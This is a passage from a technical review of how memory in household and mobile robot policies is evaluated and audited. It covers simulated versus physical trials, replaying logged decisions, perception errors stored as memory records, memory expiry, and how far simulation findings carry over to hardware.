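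There is a good case for these simplifications. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary household benchmarks mix failures of memory with failures of exploration, planning and manipulation. If their robot could search the cabinets, one that searched well but had no memory might beat one that had an excellent memory but searched poorly. If somebody moved the mug before the request, a robot that remembered exactly where the mug had been would fail. Without resets, the second memory system tested would have to work in a kitchen that the first had rearranged. Without known facts, researchers could neither build RoboMME's oracle nor show that all 53 MeMoREval tasks are solvable.

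Researchers can then relax one simplification at a time. Wang and colleagues replaced short histories with longer ones by joining the experiences of 10 or 11 tasks, and kept the grading the same. A memory that only keeps a running transcript did much worse, because the earlier observations no longer fitted into what the agent could read. The longer history is the likely cause, since the tasks were the same.

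## What changes on physical robots in use

When Zhang and colleagues repeated their audit on a physical two-armed robot, it chose the correct target given its past in only 6 of 32 executions of one task and 8 of 32 of another. The two tasks were Put Back, the task with the trays, and Repick. In Repick, the robot had to select an object, and the correct one depended on an event it had only observed, the lifting of one of the objects.

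The researchers retrained parts of Mem-0 for this robot and froze them before the test. For each task, they prepared eight pairs of histories that shared the same current input. The robot acted on each history twice, once with each of two random seeds, for a total of 32 executions per task. Before each execution, the researchers reset the scene. The robot then carried out a saved opening movement and continued using fresh camera images.

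| Result | Put Back | Repick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct target | 6 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Chose a wrong target | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Made no clear choice | 19 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Mixed or other | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Completed a manipulation | 9 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Completed it at the wrong target | 5 of 9 | 5 of 10 |
| Completed the whole task correctly | 4 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| Pairs correct in all four executions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

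When the robot made a clear choice in Put Back, it was right half the time, which is what random choice between the pair's two trays would give. The researchers also compared executions with the same seed but different memories. In 16 such comparisons, the arm's direction changed to follow the new memory three times, changed the opposite way three times and stayed the same nine times.

The seed moved the arm far more than the memory did. Changing the seed altered the joint angles by 0.0674 radians (3.9 degrees), and exchanging the memory altered them by 0.0076 radians (0.4 degrees), about a ninth as much. If different seeds push the arm in unrelated directions, averaging over $n$ executions divides their effect by $\sqrt{n}$. The random part of the average would shrink to the size of the memory effect only after about

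$$\left(\frac{0.0674}{0.0076}\right)^2 \approx 79$$

executions with each memory. Someone who simply watches the robot is therefore unlikely to notice an effect this small, while two queries with the same seed reveal it immediately.

These figures come from a weak policy. The robot completed a manipulation in fewer than a third of the executions, whereas the simulated Mem-0 had completed every ordinary run of Put Back. Most executions ended without a clear choice, so they provide little evidence about whether memory would have guided one. The operators labelled the choices, and no independent person checked the labels blind to the correct answers. Retraining also made the network different from the one tested in the simulated audit.

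### What each method requires

In this experiment, running the policy again on saved inputs reproduced its actions exactly, but when the real arm repeated the same opening movement, it did not then move in the same direction as before. This difference matters for every method of tracing an action back to memory, because some methods only run the network, while others depend on physical events repeating.

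| Method | Same current input twice | Knowledge of what really happened | Internal states | Extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading notes or a map | No | To check whether they are true | No | No |
| Probing | No | To label the training examples | Yes | No |
| Replacing activations | Yes | To judge whether the new action is right | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the history or removing a record | Yes | To judge whether the new action is right | No | Yes |
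| Auditing with two pasts | Yes | To decide which action each past warrants | Only to exchange the memory | Yes |

To compare what happens after the first movement, investigators also have to restore the scene exactly. They can do all this in a simulator, but normally can't do any of it with a robot in somebody's kitchen, so they need substitutes.

### Replaying a logged decision

Although a camera never records exactly the same image twice, an investigator can run the policy on a recorded image as often as necessary. If the log contains the whole current input, the memory, the random seed and the exact version of the network, the investigator can test a single decision as strictly as in a simulator, without moving the robot.

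Replay doesn't always reproduce the original output, though. The UCLA study *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* set its language model's randomness to zero and still got different results from identical prompts. Between two runs, the share of searches that began in the right room differed by 1.9 percentage points on average and by 6.3 in one household. An investigator should therefore replay the unedited decision several times before removing a record.

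An alternative past is harder to get for a physical robot because it has lived through only one. The investigator has to edit the robot's memory or use one recorded on another day. The light and the other objects on the table were different that day, so the comparison again needs a control that uses another day's memory of the same tray. Nobody can confirm that a past from another day could have led to the present scene, whereas both pasts in the simulated audit demonstrably did.

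Replay also stops after one action chunk, because the log has no images of the path the robot didn't take. If it went to tray A, the log cannot show what the camera would have seen on the way to B. The investigator can also replay later decisions in the log, but the earlier choice has already affected them. Once the arm is above tray A, its posture and the camera image both favour A, so swapping the memory may no longer change the action. Replaying too early does not help either, because the first readings can be ambiguous, as they were in the simulated runs.

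Within these limits, replay can find causes that further visits by the robot would miss. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, a vision-language model missed the Spot robot's target object in 21 of 63 images where a person could see it. The researchers then gave the model the same saved images with different wording. A plain paraphrase changed none of the answers. A broader description, such as "find the chair" instead of the blue office chair, recovered 11 of the 21 misses but also led the model to accept a different chair. Since the images were identical, the wording must have changed the model's answers.

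### Substitutes for resets, labels and access

An investigator can restage a scene by closing the drawer and putting the scissors back. In the physical audit, however, repeated trials came out differently even though the researchers controlled the resets. Restaged trials can therefore show how often a robot makes a mistake in similar circumstances, but they can't establish what caused a particular mistake.

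Physical robots in use also lack a true record of what happened. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with coding agents, which can check a program's exit code to learn whether it succeeded and can read a file in full at any time. A robot's gripper closes without indicating whether it holds the cup, and its camera captures only part of the room.

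Researchers usually use human labels instead. To test their own robot system, Thea, the researchers had two people independently label 90 moments from complete recordings, then rewatch the recordings to settle disagreements. In part of their study, the Spot researchers avoided labelling by removing the objects themselves, so they knew which memories were out of date. Neither method helps with an event that nobody saw and no camera recorded. If nobody remembers moving the scissors, an investigator can establish that the record was wrong on Wednesday but not when it became wrong.

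Access to internal states depends on who is investigating. A manufacturer that runs its own policy can save the activations and train a probe on them. Thea's decisions come from GPT-5.5, a commercial model whose internal states its users can't inspect. Outsiders can still test whether a record affected such a model's decision by changing the text and images it receives. But if the record had no effect, they can't tell whether the model failed to extract the fact from it or extracted the fact and didn't use it.

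A moving robot also has little time for additional queries. Torne and colleagues describe a limit of a few hundred milliseconds for processing the robot's observations. Comparing two memories with three seeds takes six queries, so at 300 milliseconds each the robot would have to wait 1.8 seconds before every chunk. The investigator can run the same queries later on another computer, without the time limit, to explain a wrong movement, but that is too late to prevent it.

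### Perception errors stored as facts

On a real robot, a recognition error can enter the memory and look like any other record. Thea keeps a graph of objects with their positions, the time it last saw them and the source of the information. After each manipulation, it updates the graph only if a separate vision-language model judges that the action succeeded. Once the model confirms that the robot has grasped a cup, for example, the graph shows the robot holding the cup and no longer lists it on the table.

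This evaluator judged 93.3% of the 90 labelled moments correctly. All its errors were false successes, which cause memory to record an action as completed when it wasn't. It judged 6.7% of the failed actions and 13.3% of the unfinished ones to be successes.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how much checking and retrying help, and it can be used to estimate how often such false records arise. Let an attempt succeed with probability $p$, let the evaluator be right with probability $\alpha$, and let the robot try up to $k$ times. The robot retries with probability $r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$. The chance that a step ends with a failure recorded as a success is then

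$$(1-p)(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}.$$

With the paper's example values ($p = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.93$, $k = 5$), the false-success rate is about 1.8% per accepted step. By the paper's calculation, checking and retrying raise the success rate of a five-step task from 33% to 91%. About 9% of such tasks would contain a false success, so nearly all the remaining failures would leave a false record. The model assumes that attempts are independent and that the evaluator errs equally often in both directions. This evaluator did not, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

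The Spot robot had the opposite problem. Its vision-language model often missed objects that were present, but in 193 images it never reported an absent one. It missed the blue chair in 10 of 15 images and the red stool in 10 of 16, but found the orange cone in all 16.

Looking again hardly helped. When the robot left and returned to almost the same position, the model gave the same answer as on the previous visit in 90% of cases. A rule that discards a memory after one to three misses removed all eight outdated memories but kept only three of the eight valid ones. Waiting for six misses kept two more valid ones. The model also failed to recognise the object in all 12 cases where it was still there and an earlier picture of it was shown next to the current view.

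They concluded that the robot should stop navigating to a memory it can't confirm, but should not record that the object is gone. One failed visit makes the memory "suspect", and a second from a clearly different position makes it "dormant". A later sighting restores it. In three test situations, a version that kept no record of its earlier failed visit chose the same empty location again each time, while the version with this rule chose to explore elsewhere. An operator drove the robot on long routes, so the test compares decisions, not complete searches. The rule also helps investigators because the log contains "not confirmed", which is true, instead of "absent", which may be false.

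### Memory that changes after the event

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out that keeping every record makes a robot's memory large and slow to search, while deleting records early loses information the robot may still need. Early deletion also removes evidence that an investigator would need.

*Learning to Forget* shows how quickly this can happen. Its system, H²-EMV, gives every item in its tree of observations and summaries an expiry time:

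$$\tau = t_{\text{end}} + \Delta t \cdot \gamma,$$

where $t_{\text{end}}$ is the end of the period it describes, $\Delta t$ is a default lifetime and $\gamma$ gives the highest summaries longer lives. The default might be 15 minutes for a raw observation and a day for a completed goal. When an item expires, a language model rates its relevance and can extend its life. Otherwise the system replaces the item with a placeholder that contains only the time span and the first line of its summary. The placeholder at least marks the gap, so an investigator can see that something happened in that period and that the details have gone.

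The robot learns from its users what to remember. If someone asks about a forgotten detail and then tells the robot to remember such things, the robot changes its rules for what is relevant. In simulated household histories, this raised the share of fully correct answers from 20% in the first round of questions to 34% in the second. For a version that forgot nothing, the share fell from 48% to 28% as its memory filled up. Learning from feedback is useful to the robot's owner, but an investigator who questions the robot and gives it feedback can change the memory under investigation. Investigators can avoid this problem by copying the memory before they question the robot.

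The memory can also lag behind events. When H²-EMV ran live on ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot in Karlsruhe, updates took 47 seconds on average and up to 7.2 minutes when a lot was happening. Meanwhile, the robot answered questions from the last completed version of its memory. A record time-stamped 10:00 may therefore not have been available to the robot at 10:01.

A summary can keep a fact but lose the reason for it. In the UCLA study, the robot rewrote its notes every night. A week after the ill resident had recovered, the notes contained 426 statements that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none mentioned the illness. The researchers then told one version of the robot about the illness the night before it began. That version correctly predicted where the resident's belongings would go, but in seven of eight runs a later rewrite removed the cause. Someone who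 read those notes a month later would learn that a glass is often on the bedside table in the afternoon, but not that this was true only while the resident was ill.

Keeping the original sightings solves much of this and takes little storage, less than 75 kilobytes a day in that study. Camera images need far more space. In MeMoREval, Wang and colleagues let the model that writes the memory decide which frames to save. It kept 8% to 55% of them, depending on the memory system, and the average success rate fell in every system. If the robot discards an image because it seems unimportant, the investigator can't examine it either.

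### Trials on physical robots

Robots have run for long periods outside such tests. According to the survey *Physical AI*, the STRANDS project accumulated 104 days of autonomous operation over four deployments, and a robot from Physical Intelligence made espresso for 13 hours. The survey suggests measuring such trials by uptime and by the number of human interventions per operating hour. These figures are useful to the robot's operators, but they don't measure memory. A robot may make coffee all day without needing to remember anything for more than a minute, and a count of interventions doesn't distinguish memory failures, such as forgetting a step, from other failures, such as letting a cup slip.

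The ARMAR-7 deployment lasted several weeks and did test memory, but the researchers assessed its answers only qualitatively. For quantitative results, they used 35 recordings of the robot, 20.5 hours in total, which they joined in random order with invented dates to make longer histories. Most failures happened in retrieval, when the search missed an answer that was still in the tree. This is one of the few studies of a real robot's memory to locate the source of its errors. However, the test consisted of questions about the past, so it doesn't show what memory contributed to the robot's movements.

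Other physical trials are much shorter and deliberately change the scene:

| Trial | What the robot did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped with an arm | Visited three objects in turn, in three buildings or rooms | Researchers moved one of the targets |
| Wheeled robot with an arm | Fetched and placed objects in four laboratory rooms | Researchers moved the target after the robot had located it |
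| Mobile robot in an office | Followed the same route on four visits and kept its map | A large shelf moved between visits |

In *OmniNav* (2026), a quadruped robot reached all three objects in each of three attempts in a home office. *Dynamic Resilient Spatio-Semantic Memory with Hybrid Localization for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares its memory with the earlier system DynaMem in laboratory rooms. Both systems used the same motor control and positioning software, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to memory. In an office trial from *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026), new observations contradicted the stored map around a shelf, so the robot inspected that area more closely. That trial was a demonstration without success rates.

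Finding a moved object doesn't prove that the robot corrected its memory. *Learning to Evolve* (2026), a study of humanoid navigation, reports results with and without memory updates. The version that couldn't update its memory still succeeded when the object was close enough to its old location for the robot to see it on arrival. The study counts a trial as a failure if the robot only reaches the old location, and as a success if it correctly reports that somebody has removed the object.

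Tests of how memory guides physical robots' actions also tend to have few repetitions. Torne and colleagues ran each policy ten times on each of five recipes, in kitchens that are among the most demanding test settings. Wang and colleagues demonstrated MeMoREval's procedure with two deliveries by the physical version of their simulated robot. In one, the robot threw away a drink can and later had to fetch the fruit that had stood beside it. In the other, it moved a lemon to another table, then had to recall that the lemon's plate had been orange and fetch the apple that had been to its right.

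The robot completed both deliveries without help, although people had labelled the objects and their relations in its map by hand. It used written notes, camera frames and a graph of object positions. The researchers describe the two runs as a feasibility test. They report no physical run without memory, so the deliveries don't show how much each kind of record contributed.

### Should results from simulators carry over?

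The best reason to expect findings from simulation to hold on physical robots is that many of them concern the network and its design, which don't depend on where the images come from. If the part that moves the arm receives only a written subtask in a simulator, the same is true in a kitchen. Physical trials also agree with simulated ones in some respects. Chameleon chose the right plate or cup far more often than chance, and SimpleMemVLA returned blocks to the correct mat in most trials, so learned memory can guide a real arm. In both the physical and simulated audits, a change in the action was a poor sign of a correct choice.

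Simulators also allow comparisons that are impossible in a real home, where the same days can't be repeated. *NavHarness* (2026) compared a simulated robot's performance with and without a step that condenses experience into long-term memory. The robot made ten tours of each of 36 houses over several simulated days, starting each tour from a new place as if someone had switched it off in between. Success rose from 72.8% to 80.5% with the step, and the difference can be attributed to it because everything else was the same.

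However, a policy for a physical robot is usually a different network from the one used in simulation and is trained on different data, as Mem-0 was. The simulator may also lack the errors that matter most in a home. Nobody could have used a simulator with perfect object recognition to predict that a robot would overlook a blue chair in two thirds of the images but never an orange cone. Testing a memory system only on correct records doesn't show how it handles false ones. People add to the difficulty by moving things for reasons the robot doesn't observe.

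The two arguments apply to different kinds of result. Findings about which information can reach the action should carry over to a physical robot if the design stays the same. Success rates and the size of memory effects should not be expected to carry over, because they depend on the trained weights, the quality of perception and the variability of the movements. Mem-0's rate of correct choices in simulation therefore cannot be used to predict how a robot with retrained modules will choose. To isolate the effect of moving to hardware, researchers would have to audit the same weights on matching pairs of histories in simulation and on the robot. Zhang and colleagues retrained the modules, so this comparison was not possible.
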